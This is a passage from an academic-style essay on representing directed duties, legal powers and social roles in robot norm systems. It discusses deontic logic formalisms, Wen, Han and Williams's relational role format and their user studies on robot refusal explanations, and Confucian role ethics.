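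Markovich's formula for power covers such appointments. It states that x has a power over y to perform a legal act exactly when, necessarily, if x performs the act, y gains or loses a duty or a power. She limits this to acts that legal rules create, such as sales and wills. She could sign a paper before witnesses to try to transfer Trump Tower to her reader, but the paper would have no legal effect, because she has no power over the owner's rights. Markovich concedes that the formula allows "trivial" powers. If the law already guaranteed that Sam had the duty, the conditional would be true whatever the visitor declared.

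Rong and Ding add time to the logic, so their formula for power means that x can now do something that ensures a change in duties at the next moment. In their example, someone who has received an offer to buy a phone can accept it, after which the buyer must pay and the seller must hand over the phone. The father can likewise act now to release the tutor, after which it no longer owes him what it promised. Rong and Ding also prove that a program could in principle decide which formulas of their logic are valid.

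They acknowledge that their formula concerns what x is physically able to do. If Riley has no voice and no phone, the formula makes it false that Riley can give Sam a duty, although Riley still has the authority to do so. The visitor with the coffee, however, satisfies the formula. Rong and Ding suggest an alternative in which x has the power if a certain act by x would always be followed by the change. This includes Riley, but it still includes the visitor, because neither version distinguishes causing a change from doing something that counts as making one.

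### The power to keep something secret

Directed duties and powers come together in confidentiality. Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, use them to separate several things that people mean by a right to privacy. They add an operator K[a], read "a knows that", and write ◇ for "it is possible that". One of their formulas is for cases in which someone can't avoid having access to private information:

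□(□◇K[b] p → ◇E[a] O[b→a] ¬E[b] ◇K[c] p)

If b inevitably has access to p, then a can give b a duty, owed to a, not to make p accessible to c. A robot that washes a patient can hardly avoid learning about the patient's body. Under the formula, the patient has the power to forbid the robot to tell a visitor what it has seen. The formula also covers the case where the teacher tells the tutor it may reveal Jesse's condition. The tutor owes its silence to Jesse, so the teacher's permission doesn't end the duty.

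Markovich and colleagues also want to protect people from unwelcome comments by those who help them. They change the end of the formula so that a can forbid b to let a know that p. This fits the patient's situation poorly, because the patient usually knows the fact already and would want to stop the robot from remarking on it.

A person's freedom to keep a secret also needs protection from other people's powers. In Hohfeld's terms, Jesse needs an immunity, which means that nobody can give Jesse a duty to disclose the condition. Markovich and colleagues include this as a separate formula, because a privilege alone would end if someone with the relevant power ordered Jesse to speak. They call their work a first step and have yet to deal with exceptions to these rights, such as an emergency in which a doctor needs to know about Jesse's condition.

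### Acting in a role

Suppose Riley and Sam are also friends, and Riley comes to dinner at Sam's home and says, "Take out the trash." Riley is speaking as a friend, so Sam can laugh and refuse. But Riley still supervises Sam, so a rule that depends only on who supervises whom would give Sam an employee's duty. Limiting the rule to the workplace doesn't solve the problem, because Riley can speak as a friend in the office and send a work order to Sam's home.

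Olga Pacheco and José Carmo's role-based logic of 2003 can express this distinction. Its action operator includes a role as well as an agent, so E[a:r] p means that a, acting in role r, brings it about that p. The same words from Riley can then count as an order when Riley speaks as a supervisor but not when Riley speaks as a friend. The logic lets a robot record the role in which someone is speaking, but the robot still has to work out which role that is.

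*A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, by Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, includes roles in its counts-as rules. A physical action counts as an institutional action when someone who plays a given role performs it. The paper separates this from one physical action causing another, which is the distinction needed for the spilled coffee.

Organisation models for software agents also make roles explicit. Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier introduced one called MOISE+ in 2002. Its structural part lists roles and the links between them, such as authority. Its functional part divides the organisation's goals into missions, and its deontic part specifies which missions each role permits or obliges an agent to commit to. An obligation in MOISE+ therefore relates a role to a mission, but it doesn't identify the party to whom the duty is owed. In their example of a football team, the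 coach has authority over the players, including the goalkeeper, but the obligations don't specify whether the goalkeeper owes a mission to the coach or to the other players.

Knowing people's roles may still not be enough to understand what they are doing. In *Commitments, Expectations, Affordances and Susceptibilities*, Sileno, Boer and van Engers start from the view that legal relationships follow from the roles people play. They point out that a sale can look normal but be a cover for money laundering. The buyer and seller both do what their roles require, but their motives differ from those in an ordinary sale. Sileno and colleagues therefore want to add intentions to roles.

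Sileno and colleagues illustrate their design with Ulysses, who orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and to ignore whatever he asks until the ship has passed the Sirens. The sailors normally carry out their captain's orders, but during this part of the voyage, an order to untie him makes them avoid untying him. Sileno and colleagues distinguish this from not responding at all, which is how the sailors, with wax in their ears, treat the Sirens.

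In Hohfeld's terms, Ulysses uses his power as captain to give himself a temporary disability. He remains captain throughout, so sailors who followed the rule "do what the captain orders" would untie him. A care robot could face a similar case if a patient told it in the morning to refuse any request for cigarettes that evening. A designer could represent the morning's instruction as removing the patient's power to give the later order. Whether the patient should be able to give up that power is a moral question that the notation does not settle. When Sileno and colleagues described their design, they had only a preliminary prototype, and they report no tests.

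### How much of the complaint remains

The complaint that deontic logic has no roles combines two omissions, because a duty can be owed to a particular person without depending on a role. If one stranger promises to watch another's suitcase, the promise creates a directed duty of this kind, and neither needs to hold a position in any organisation. A museum guard has a duty to lock the doors because of the job, though it may be hard to say whom the guard would wrong by forgetting. Adding roles to a robot's norms therefore doesn't necessarily specify to whom each duty is owed.

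Standard deontic logic (SDL) alone cannot express duties owed to someone or powers that come with a role. But by 1995 logicians had added a way to specify to whom a duty is owed, and by 2002 the deontic part of MOISE+ included explicit roles. Roles had appeared even earlier as ordinary conditions in rules. Sergot discusses a rule language that Ronald Lee published in 1988, with the example of a university car park where administrators may park freely, faculty need a permit, and students must park elsewhere. Wen's 2021 complaint was therefore fair about the operators O, P and F on their own, but too broad as a criticism of deontic logic.

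The objection had more force against robots. Most of these logics come from legal theory or from research on software agents, and a definition of a directed duty doesn't enable a machine to recognise one. Jesse's tutor would have to work out from a conversation who made a promise to whom, in what role each person spoke, and whether "never mind" came from someone who could release it from the duty. Language models might help, but their trouble with "may" and "or" suggests that a person should check the result.

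If the tutor does have the other candidates stored as counterparties, it can explain that giving Jesse the answer would be unfair to them. This is a better reason for refusing than "I am your teacher", which leaves Jesse to guess why being the teacher matters during an exam.

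## A robot norm format that names roles

The refusal "I can't, because I am your teacher" relies on a norm format that Wen, Han and Williams (2022) designed for robots. The format keeps the operators O, P and F and adds a separate place for roles. A group that included Wen and Williams had proposed a simpler format in 2020, and its faults explain much of the later design.

### The 2020 proposal

*The Confucian Matador* (Williams, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) considers how a Confucian designer would change Malle and Scheutz's account of moral competence. Alongside a system of norms, or instead of one, the robot would need a record of the relationships among the people around it, the roles it plays in those relationships, and the actions that suit each role.

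Their format labels each agent with a role, so Student(Jake) means that Jake is a student. A norm has the form R ∧ C ⇒ A. R is a set of one or more labelled agents, C is a set of contextual conditions, which may be empty, and A is an action that suits the role. In their example, an on-duty police officer "can issue tickets" to a speeding driver:

{Police(X), Driver(Y)} ∧ {on_duty(X) ∧ speeding(Y)} ⇒ issue_tickets(X, Y)

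The formula has no deontic operator, so nothing in it settles what "can" means.

| Reading of "can" | What the norm means | If the officer lets the driver off |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The officer may issue a ticket | The officer has broken no norm |
| Duty | The officer must issue a ticket | The officer has broken a norm |
| Power | A ticket from the officer gives the driver a duty to pay | The driver has no duty to pay |

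Someone can have the power to do something without having permission to do it, as Riley did when assigning Sam work on a Sunday. Similarly, an officer might issue a valid ticket that the police chief had forbidden.

People can usually guess which meaning a speaker intends, but a robot's software has to give the arrow one meaning. If it treats the arrow as an instruction to act, a robot traffic officer will ticket every speeding driver, including one rushing a patient to hospital. If it treats the arrow as permission, the robot needs some further reason to issue any ticket. Prohibitions are also awkward to write. For the exam rule, a designer would have to invent an action such as "withhold the answers" and list it as the one that suits a teacher.

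Williams and colleagues also give each norm, and each of its parts, a lower and an upper bound on its probability. The gap between the bounds shows how much the robot doesn't know. Suppose a young person the robot has never seen sits down in the exam room. The robot might set the bounds for "this person is a student" at 0.6 and 0.9, because most of its evidence supports the claim and a little counts against it. With no evidence, the bounds would be 0 and 1. With good evidence that half of all such people are students, both would be 0.5. A single probability, like those that Tan, Brawer and Scassellati's robot stored for ownership, doesn't distinguish ignorance from a well-founded estimate of 50%.

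The format's main fault, which Williams and colleagues point out themselves, is that its roles are not relational. Police(X) and Driver(Y) describe two people separately, without specifying any relationship between them. This does little harm on the road, where any officer on duty may stop any driver, but the format fails in an office with a chain of command. Suppose the head supervises Dana, Dana supervises Riley, and Riley supervises the robot. Dana and Riley are then each both a supervisor and a subordinate. A norm against subordinates giving orders to supervisors would stop Riley from giving orders to Dana, as it should, but it would also stop Dana from giving orders to Riley. In the school with three tutors and 27 students, the labels Teacher(x) and Student(y) fit 81 pairs, but only 27 of them pair a tutor with one of that tutor's own students.

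They suggest storing roles in matching pairs instead, and inferring them from other facts:

{teach_course(X, Z) ∧ enroll_in_course(Y, Z)} ⇒ {teacher_of(X, Y), student_of(Y, X)}

If X teaches a course and Y takes it, then X is Y's teacher and Y is X's student. This is a small constitutive norm. A school with enrolment lists would not have to tell the robot separately who teaches whom, and if Jesse moved to another class, the robot could work out that it was no longer Jesse's teacher.

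The 2020 paper also proposes that every social robot should represent five relationships: owner and "ownee", supervisor and subordinate, adept and novice, teammates, and friends. A designer would add others to suit the robot's job.

### The 2022 format

The later format stores relationships as a graph. Each agent that the robot knows, including the robot itself, is a point, and a line joins any two agents who have a relationship. The label on the line lists the pairs of roles that the two hold towards each other, so a single line can record that two people are both colleagues and friends. Each pair of roles corresponds to a fact of this form:

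Rel(aᵢ, aⱼ, Roleᵢ, Roleⱼ)

It means that agent aᵢ has the first role and agent aⱼ the second. For Jesse's tutor, the fact is Rel(Nao, Jesse, Teacher, Student). A norm combines such a relationship with a context and a deontic operator:

C ∧ Rel(aᵢ, aⱼ, Roleᵢ, Roleⱼ) ⇒ D Act(a, γ)

C again stands for contextual conditions, and D is one of O, P and F. Act(a, γ) means that agent a takes the course of action γ, where a must be one of the two agents in the relationship. The exam norm becomes:

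taking_exam(aⱼ) ∧ Rel(aᵢ, aⱼ, Teacher, Student) ⇒ F Act(aᵢ, give_answer(aᵢ, aⱼ))

Because aᵢ and aⱼ are variables, this entry covers every teacher and each of that teacher's students.

The robot keeps its norms in a norm base and its facts about contexts, roles and relationships in a separate knowledge base. Given an action that the robot is considering, the algorithm returns every norm that passes four tests:

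1. The norm's operator is F.
2. The norm's action matches the action under consideration. This determines who aᵢ and aⱼ are.
3. With those names filled in, the norm's contextual conditions are in the knowledge base.
4. With those names filled in, the norm's relationship is in the knowledge base.

If no norm passes, the action counts as not forbidden. Wen and colleagues wrote the norms in Prolog, a programming language suited to this kind of matching. Another program then puts the results into sentence templates to produce either a bare refusal or one that cites the context, the role, or both.

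They call this the first computational approach that "centers relational roles in moral reasoning and communication". The claim needs all of those qualifications, because robots had stored roles and reasoned with them before 2021. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) describes a framework in which an "institution" collects the norms, roles and objects that matter in a social setting, and its designers demonstrated it in a system of humans and physical robots. The paper leaves for later work the case where two institutions apply at once, as when children play a game at school and must follow the rules of both.

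### The exam and three variants

Suppose the norm base contains only the exam norm. Jesse asks for the answer to question 7, so the action to evaluate is Act(Nao, give_answer(Nao, Jesse)). The norm's operator is F, and its action matches if aᵢ is Nao and aⱼ is Jesse. The algorithm's output then depends on the facts in the knowledge base.

| Situation | Relevant facts | Prohibitions returned |
|---|---|---|
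| The original case | taking_exam(Jesse), Rel(Nao, Jesse, Teacher, Student) | The exam norm |
| No exam | Rel(Nao, Jesse, Teacher, Student) | None |
| Jesse is also a friend | taking_exam(Jesse), Rel(Nao, Jesse, Teacher, Student), Rel(Nao, Jesse, Friend, Friend) | The exam norm |
| The robot is only a classmate | taking_exam(Jesse), Rel(Nao, Jesse, Classmate, Classmate) | None |

In the original case, both conditions of the norm are in the knowledge base, so the robot refuses.

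When there is no exam, the algorithm finds no prohibition, so the robot may explain question 7. This is the right result, but the action is only weakly permitted. The result would be the same if Jesse were taking an exam and the robot hadn't noticed, because the algorithm treats the exam condition as unmet whenever it can't find the fact taking_exam(Jesse).

For the variant with a friend, suppose the norm base also includes a norm that a friend ought to give a friend an answer when asked. This norm has the operator O, so the algorithm discards it at the first test and returns only the exam norm. The robot refuses, as it should, but without weighing friendship against the exam. The same procedure would go badly wrong if the norm base forbade teachers to bring students their bags during an exam, and Jesse, during an allergic reaction, asked for the bag with the medicine in it. The algorithm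 would return the ban and ignore any duty to help.

The algorithm ignores permissions in the same way. Suppose the rules forbid a teacher from reading exam questions aloud to a student, but explicitly permit it if the student is blind. Both norms match a blind student's request, and the algorithm returns the prohibition. To get the right result, a designer has to write the exception into the prohibition's conditions. Wen and colleagues mention other researchers' work on giving norms priorities, but their own algorithm doesn't use them. The notation therefore includes O and P, but they don't affect this check. If the norm base made the same act both obligatory and forbidden, which axiom D excludes, the algorithm would report the prohibition but not the conflict.

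The classmate variant is the most troubling. The exam norm doesn't apply, so the robot has no reason to refuse and could help Jesse cheat. A designer could add a norm for classmates, then others for siblings, janitors and so on. A single norm that forbids anyone to give answers to someone taking an exam would be simpler, but every norm in this format includes a relationship among its conditions. Replacing the two roles with variables would extend the norm to anyone who has some relationship with Jesse, but not to a stranger.

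The algorithm also checks only the requested act, not the steps needed to carry it out. If a colleague asks for a chair and the only route leads through the exam room, the algorithm doesn't account for the disturbance. Wen and colleagues suggest combining their format with planning software that examines the steps of a plan as well as its goal.

### What the separate place for roles adds

The operator F has the same meaning in all four cases, and the role only helps decide whether the norm applies. If we replace Rel(x, y, Teacher, Student) with Teaches(x, y), the exam norm becomes the quantified rule that covered the school's 870 pairs of agents. The 2022 format is therefore a conditional norm with two groups of conditions, one for the relationship and one for everything else. Like the quantified rule, it doesn't record who the robot owes its duty to.

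The format's separation of relationships from contextual conditions is partly notational. Suppose a robot teacher must not discuss its student Jesse's marks with any adult except Jesse's parents. This norm depends on two relationships, the robot's with Jesse and the adult's with Jesse, but the format has a place for only one. The designer has to put the other among the contextual conditions, where the algorithm checks it in the same way.

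Keeping roles in a separate place, Rel, is more useful when the robot explains itself. One sentence template can take the role names from Rel and produce both "you are my student and a good teacher should not…" and "Riley is my supervisor and a good subordinate should not…". If the norm used predicates such as Teaches and Supervises instead, the program would also need a list of which conditions are roles and what to call the person on each side of the relationship.

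### How people rated the explanations

Wen and colleagues tested the four kinds of explanation with 16 videos, one for each explanation in each of four scenes. In every scene, somebody asks a robot to do something that would break a role norm, and the robot refuses. Two scenes are the exam and the office where Riley is the robot's supervisor. In the third, set in a machine shop, someone asks the robot to bring Sam's toolbox while Sam, the robot's teammate, is using it. In the fourth, set in a conference room, someone asks the robot to keep Alex, the robot's friend, from finding out about a meeting.

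After excluding one person who failed an attention check, they had data from 120 people. Each person watched four videos, each with a different scene and a different kind of explanation. After each video, they rated how reliable, capable, ethical, sincere and intelligent the robot seemed, and how well they understood the way it makes decisions.

The results are Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 for the kind of explanation means the ratings were ten times as likely under statistical models that include the kind of explanation as under models that leave it out. Researchers usually count a value above 3 as evidence for an effect and a value below one third as evidence against it.

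| Rating | Bayes factor for the kind of explanation | Bayes factor for its effect varying with the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 14.5 million | 813 |
| Capability | 144 million | 42 |
| Ethicality | 5,180 | No evidence of an effect |
| Sincerity | 1.4 | 42 |
| Understanding | 45 billion | 0.8 |
| Intelligence | 16.8 million | 10 |

Most of the effect in the middle column is due to the bare refusal. People rated it below each of the other three on everything except sincerity, where there was good evidence only that it did worse than the explanation citing both context and role. The last column shows that for several ratings, the best explanation also depended on the relationship. The average scores for reliability, out of 100, are typical:

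| Robot's role | Bare refusal | Context | Role | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | 56.9 | 60.8 | 82.6 | 77.6 |
| Teacher | 67.7 | 82.5 | 65.2 | 85.7 |
| Teammate | 49.5 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 74.6 |
| Friend | 65.1 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 73.5 |

As a subordinate, the robot seemed much more reliable when it cited its role than when it cited the context (Bayes factor 206). As a teacher, it seemed more reliable when it cited the context (Bayes factor 33), and citing its role alone did no better than giving no reason. As a teammate, it benefited from citing either its role or the context. When the robot was a friend, giving a reason did not improve its ratings for intelligence or on any of the four measures of trust, though people felt they understood it better.

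Wen and colleagues reject the idea that these results show that people dislike a robot that uses its authority to refuse them, because people had no such objection when the teacher cited its role together with the exam.

A simpler explanation is that only some of the sentences contain the fact that matters. In the office, the contextual explanation is that the robot is in the workplace, which is a poor reason not to give Riley a task, since people routinely give one another tasks at work. In the exam room, the fact that Jesse is taking an exam is nearly the whole reason. Wen and colleagues explain both results along these lines. They also suggest that the reason made little difference in the scene with the friend because hiding information from someone is obviously a problem, whereas fetching a toolbox is not.

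If this is right, the experiment doesn't support general advice such as "a robot teacher should cite the context". Each relationship appeared in only one scene, so we can't separate the effect of being a teacher from the effect of that request. The scenes also differ in whom the robot refuses. In the exam room, it refuses its own student, but in the other three its relationship is with Riley, Sam or Alex, and the person asking may not know about it. A better test would have the robot teacher refuse several requests, including some that are wrong only because it is a teacher, such as a request to accept a present from a student whose work it is about to mark.

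The role explanation in the exam scene also goes beyond the robot's stored norm. The norm forbids teachers to give students answers during an exam, but the template leaves out the exam and says that "a good teacher should not give their student answers", which is often false outside exams. The contextual explanation doesn't have this fault, because the robot is Jesse's teacher and so should not give Jesse the answer while Jesse is taking an exam. People may therefore have rated the role explanation lower because of its wording, not because they thought the role irrelevant.

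These ratings concern what a robot says, which Williams and colleagues had already noted is independent of how it reasons. A robot could recite a sentence about good teachers without storing any roles, or reason with roles and leave them out of its explanations. The experiment therefore can't show that a norm base needs roles. The best argument for storing them is honesty, since a robot that cites a role it never used has misreported why it refused.

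### What a refusal implies about other cases

Wen and colleagues think that people may also have disliked the teacher's role explanation because it wrongly implies that someone else could have given Jesse the answer. They draw on the philosopher David Danks, who argues that to trust someone appropriately, we need good reason to believe they are disposed to act suitably, including in circumstances that have not arisen. Listeners use an explanation as evidence about those circumstances, so Wen and colleagues want robots to consider them before explaining themselves.

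The classmate variant shows that better wording alone can't solve the problem. A robot with only the exam norm in its norm base would give Jesse the answer if it were a classmate. Its explanation would then accurately report its norms, and the norms themselves would be at fault. Citing the exam instead would make the explanation sound better, but the robot would still help a classmate cheat.

Once someone has added the missing norms, the robot can test whether its role matters by substituting each of the other roles for its own and checking whether the act is still forbidden. With ten pairs of roles, this takes nine further runs of a simple search. Deleting the fact that the robot is Jesse's teacher was enough with the quantified rule, but it doesn't work here because every norm in this format requires a relationship. Without one, the search would find no norm that applies, even if the norm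 base also forbade siblings, classmates and janitors to give answers.

The source of the missing norms is less clear. In the 2022 work, the researchers chose a few norms as examples and warn that a fuller collection might represent only the values of people in power. In her doctoral dissertation, Wen (2023) adapts existing methods for learning norms so that the strength of the evidence determines how specific a norm's context should be. A robot that learned about exams by watching teachers would similarly have to decide whether it had learned a norm for teachers or one for everybody.

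A robot may also have several reasons to refuse a request and need to choose which to give. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a robot asked to steal something refuses because it would have to travel noisily during quiet hours, which makes it seem to condone the theft. They suggest that priorities among norms could help a robot give the most important reason.

Wen and Williams returned to this question in 2025 with Hanson, Briggs and other colleagues. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* examines requests that are both wrong and difficult for the robot. In the study's videos, someone tells a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto Gabbie, who is asleep. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The robot can refuse without giving a reason, say that the act would be wrong, say how likely it is to fail, or give both reasons.

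Each of 97 people chose the best reply to three of these requests, which makes 291 choices.

| Reply | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| The act would be wrong | 132 |
| The act would be wrong and the robot might fail | 126 |
| No reason | 20 |
| The robot might fail | 13 |

The choices hardly changed with how wrong or how difficult the act was. Some people thought difficulty was irrelevant when someone might get hurt, while others wanted to know what the robot could and couldn't do. Hanson and colleagues had told everyone about the robot's abilities beforehand, which may have made that information seem less useful than it would be in practice. They didn't test roles, but nearly nine in ten choices included the moral reason. This suggests that Jesse's tutor should always mention the rule against helping a candidate, and add that it is Jesse's teacher only if that explains something more.

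### Whether reminding people of their roles changes what they do

A robot can also mention a listener's role to influence them. *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments on this with 316 American crowdworkers. Each worker counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in two passages and watched a video of a Nao robot in between. The robot told some workers that anyone who accepts payment is obliged to provide good data, and told others that "a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing high quality data". It only thanked the rest and told them to continue.

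The researchers expected both messages to help, and the one about obligation to help more in such a short encounter. They also gave everyone a questionnaire about doing paid work well. The four experiments differed in when people filled it in. The last two columns of the table give Bayes factors for an effect of the message.

| Order of events | People | Change in accuracy | Change in attitude to careful work |
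|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, count, message, questionnaire, count | 55 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Questionnaire, count, message, count, questionnaire | 48 | 0.30 | 3.1 |
| Count, message, count, questionnaire | 108 | 0.11 | Not measured |
| Count, message, questionnaire, count | 105 | 15.1 | Not measured |

The role message improved accuracy only when people filled in their first questionnaire between the message and the second count. It improved their attitude only when they had answered the questionnaire at the start and did the second count straight after the message. Neither message had a clear effect on how long people worked, how strong they thought the norm was, or how carefully they intended to work in future.

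Wen and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire let people reflect on their role and that the second count let them practise it. This fits the Confucian view of moral development, but the gain in accuracy may have a more mundane explanation. The questionnaire repeatedly mentions "a job I am paid to do", which echoes "paid research participant" in the role message, so those workers may simply have received the same reminder twice. The researchers recognise that this may have made the role message more prominent. Across the four experiments, only two of 16 tests gave clear evidence that the message had an effect, and Wen and colleagues accept that some of their findings could be false positives.

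In an earlier study, *Investigating Robot Moral Advice to Deter Cheating Behavior* (Kim, Wen and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers played a dice game in which they could cheat to increase their bonus. Beforehand, some heard advice from a robot or a human. One version said that cheating is morally wrong, another that it would make the listener a cheater, and a third described what a good member of the crowdworking community would do. The third version could reduce cheating when a human gave it, but none of the three did when the robot gave them. One possible reason is that listeners could see the human, but not the robot, as a fellow member of the community.

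## Whether norms come from roles

In Wen, Han and Williams's format, being Jesse's teacher is a condition that makes a norm apply. Confucian role ethicists give roles more weight, holding that the tutor's duties to Jesse come from being Jesse's teacher, and that even a complete list of permitted and forbidden acts would leave out what makes someone a good teacher.

### Persons as the sum of their roles

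The philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont argue that Confucius's ethics is a role ethics, not the virtue ethics that many commentators take it to be. In their essay collection *Confucian Role Ethics* (2016), they reject the view that people are separate, self-interested individuals and start from the idea that people consist of their relationships. Elsewhere they call human beings "the sum of the roles we live in consonance with our fellows".

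Nuyen (2007), in *Confucian Ethics as Role-Based Ethics*, argues that we cannot say what a person ought to do without saying what it is to be a person, which for a Confucian depends on the person's roles. Nuyen (2009), in *Moral Obligation and Moral Motivation in Confucian Role-Based Ethics*, adds that people discover their obligations by educating themselves into their roles, and that pure moral reasoning is not enough. In a review of Ames's work, however, Nuyen finds Ames's contrast with the West a little misleading, because some Western philosophers have held similar views of the self.

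Confucians call this education self-cultivation. Its aim is *ren*, which translators render as benevolence, goodness or humaneness. People show *ren* through *li*, the rituals and customary manners of a community, including everyday greetings. According to Williams and colleagues, a learner observes how people treat one another, reflects on it, and then practises. By repeating this, a beginner can become a developing learner, then a *junzi* (an exemplary person), and finally a sage. Nobody can do this alone; a doctor, for example, learns benevolence from treating patients, who take part in the process.

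Zhu, Williams and Wen (2021) report in *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots* that the political philosopher Daniel Bell distinguishes a strong and a weak version of role ethics. The strong version, which Ames defends, holds that roles determine the content of our obligations, while the weak version, which Bell prefers, holds that they only limit what we ought to do. An engineer who stores roles as conditions on norms can accept the weak version without changing anything. The strong version still needs an account of how a role produces a norm, and *An Alternative to Individualism*, an article sympathetic to role ethics, calls this the work the theory most needs.

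### Five relationships for people and five for robots

Confucians traditionally recognise five cardinal relationships: parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger sibling, ruler and minister, and friend and friend. Three belong to the family and one to politics, and friendship connects the two. Each relationship develops particular virtues, such as faithfulness between friends. Confucians expect people to carry what they learn at home into public life, so a good son or daughter is the model for a loyal minister.

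Only friendship clearly suits a robot. Williams and colleagues therefore kept it and replaced the other four in their 2020 proposal.

| Relationship | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and "ownee" | Ownership | An elderly person and a personal service robot |
| Supervisor and subordinate | Rank in an organisation | An employee who gives a robot a cleaning task |
| Adept and novice | A difference in skill | A robot tutor and a child |
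| Teammates | Equal standing in an organisation | A robot and an astronaut who do maintenance together |
| Friends | A social tie between equals | A robot companion and a child in hospital |

They acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be friends with a robot. The list also doesn't quite cover Jesse's tutor. "Adept and novice" describes the difference in skill, but a clever older pupil is also an adept and has no authority to run an exam. A school would have to add a teacher and student relationship, as the 2022 format does.

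### The argument from degrees

The case against lists of permitted acts can take the form of a short argument:

1. People can be better or worse in a role, and nobody can list in advance everything that being good in it involves.
2. A verdict that an act is permitted or forbidden only places the act on one side of a line.
3. So no set of these verdicts captures what it is to be good in a role.

Zhu, Williams and Wen come close to this in *Confucian Robot Ethics* (2019), where they write that becoming a good person depends on how well we live our roles.

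One teacher can be better than another even when neither has broken a norm. Suppose two tutors obey every exam rule, and both explain question 7 the next day. One reads out the solution. The other asks Jesse to try again and notices that Jesse has confused area with perimeter. The second is the better teacher. Simpler roles leave less room for such differences. Someone whose only job is to lock a museum at night does that job fully by locking the doors.

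A role can be performed better or worse without being open-ended. Some sprinters are better than others, but only their times count in a race. Teaching has no such measure because what helps depends on the student. Zhu and colleagues (2021) imagine a woman called Tina who buys a companion robot. Designers can give the robot some general obligations in advance, but it must learn from Tina's goals, needs and habits what being a good companion to her involves, and it may have to drop some of its original obligations.

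In standard deontic logic (SDL), a verdict only separates permitted acts from forbidden ones. Reading out the solution and finding the student's mistake are both optional for a tutor, and SDL cannot rank one above the other. Models that rank worlds can, but if the tutor finds the mistake in all the best worlds, the obligation operator O makes finding it obligatory, and a tutor that only reads out the solution has failed in a duty. To avoid this, a logician must mark separately which worlds are good enough.

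Malle and colleagues give each norm a degree of force, but this is of limited help. If nobody demands that a tutor stay late to help a struggling student, staying late gets a force of 0, the same as opening a window.

Several yes-or-no verdicts can together describe a scale. An exam board that sets a minimum mark for each grade decides only whether a candidate has reached each minimum, but those decisions rank the candidates by grade. A norm base could similarly specify what a teacher must do to count as adequate, good or excellent. The fact that teaching can be better or worse is therefore not enough to support the conclusion, which also requires that good teaching be open-ended.

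That is a problem for lists of forbidden acts more than for deontic operators. The obligation operator O can apply to the sentence "the tutor helps Jesse learn as well as it can", which covers situations nobody foresaw. This formula is hard to follow because the robot must still work out what would help Jesse. The formula also makes every small shortfall a violation. The argument succeeds against a robot that only checks acts against a list of forbidden ones, but it does not show that deontic logic cannot express the demands of a role.

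The argument also doesn't show that norms come from roles. A virtue ethicist could accept every step and say that the better tutor is more patient and perceptive. *Virtues and Roles in Early Confucian Ethics* describes a growing scholarly debate over whether virtues or roles are fundamental in early Confucian texts.

### Rules that mention roles

Williams and colleagues also object that rule-based ethics puts individual liberty ahead of other people's needs. That may be a fair complaint about some political theories, but the deontic operators don't favour either one. The obligation operator O can apply to "everyone looks after their neighbours" as easily as to "everyone leaves their neighbours alone".

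A universal rule can also mention roles, as the quantified rule for teachers does. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard goes further and derives the authority of roles from Kant's ethics. Zhu and colleagues (2021) explain that she thinks rational beings should take on only roles consistent with the categorical imperative, Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle, and should give up roles that bring their duties into conflict. Tim Dare, who thinks roles are more basic, objects that this makes roles depend on a moral theory for both their content and their force. In his view, the norms for fathers and friends come from a community's practices and attitudes, while those for doctors and engineers come from whoever designed the profession.

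Ames and Rosemont would reject both accounts as they stand, because they deny that roles come with preset standards. Their defender Ni says that right and wrong emerge from particular interactions between the people who live the roles. If so, a rule for all teachers may miss what Jesse needs today. But the judgement that this tutor ought to slow down for Jesse now still states an obligation, which O can express. Ni's point is about how people reach such a judgement, and O does not specify how they do so.

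If rules cannot specify in advance what a good teacher does, a robot might learn it from examples. In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2019), Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues formalised part of this idea, learning virtue from exemplars. Zhu and colleagues mention that designers might combine this work with relational roles. Learning from exemplars fits the Confucian advice to observe how others live their roles, but the robot would need a way to tell a good teacher from one who is only popular.

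The role ethicists leave room for deontic norms. Williams and colleagues say that a robot could use deontic norms, or calculate benefits, to judge which acts are benevolent in a given role, as long as roles remain its basic representation. The 2021 paper ends with a larger concession, that any judgement of what is benevolent in a role will rest on norms that record a community's consensus. In such a robot, norms determine what counts as being a good teacher, whereas the strong version of role ethics requires norms to come from roles. A role ethicist can reply that the consensus developed from generations of people living the role, which is plausible as history, but the robot still receives the results as norms.

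### Bad roles and wrongs without roles

If norms come from roles, it is unclear how anyone could criticise a role. *Role Ethics and Criticism*, a blog post, considers a "simple role ethics" on which people should be like others who hold the same role. On this view, Jesse's tutor should leak answers if other tutors do. The post points out that in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, people are clearly expected to judge how others live their roles, so a plausible role ethics must be more complex.

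Zhu and colleagues collect several versions of this worry in their 2021 paper. Christine Swanton argues that most of a community may practise and approve of a bad role, and concludes that virtues are more fundamental than roles. Kathleen Higgins thinks Ames idealises the family, and fears that strong pressure to conform would oppress sexual minorities and others who live their roles in unusual ways. Bell wants standards from outside the roles, such as human rights, partly because a person's roles can conflict. For example, a care robot whose patient refuses medication must choose between protecting the patient's health and respecting the patient's wishes.

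Ni answers that these critics have fixed, abstract roles in mind, such as those in the old doctrine that a woman must obey her father, then her husband, then her son. Ames defines moral conduct as conduct that helps people grow in the roles they share, so a role that degrades someone would fail his test. This answers the charge of conformity well, but it makes growth the standard for judging roles, so we need to know what counts as growth before we can apply it.

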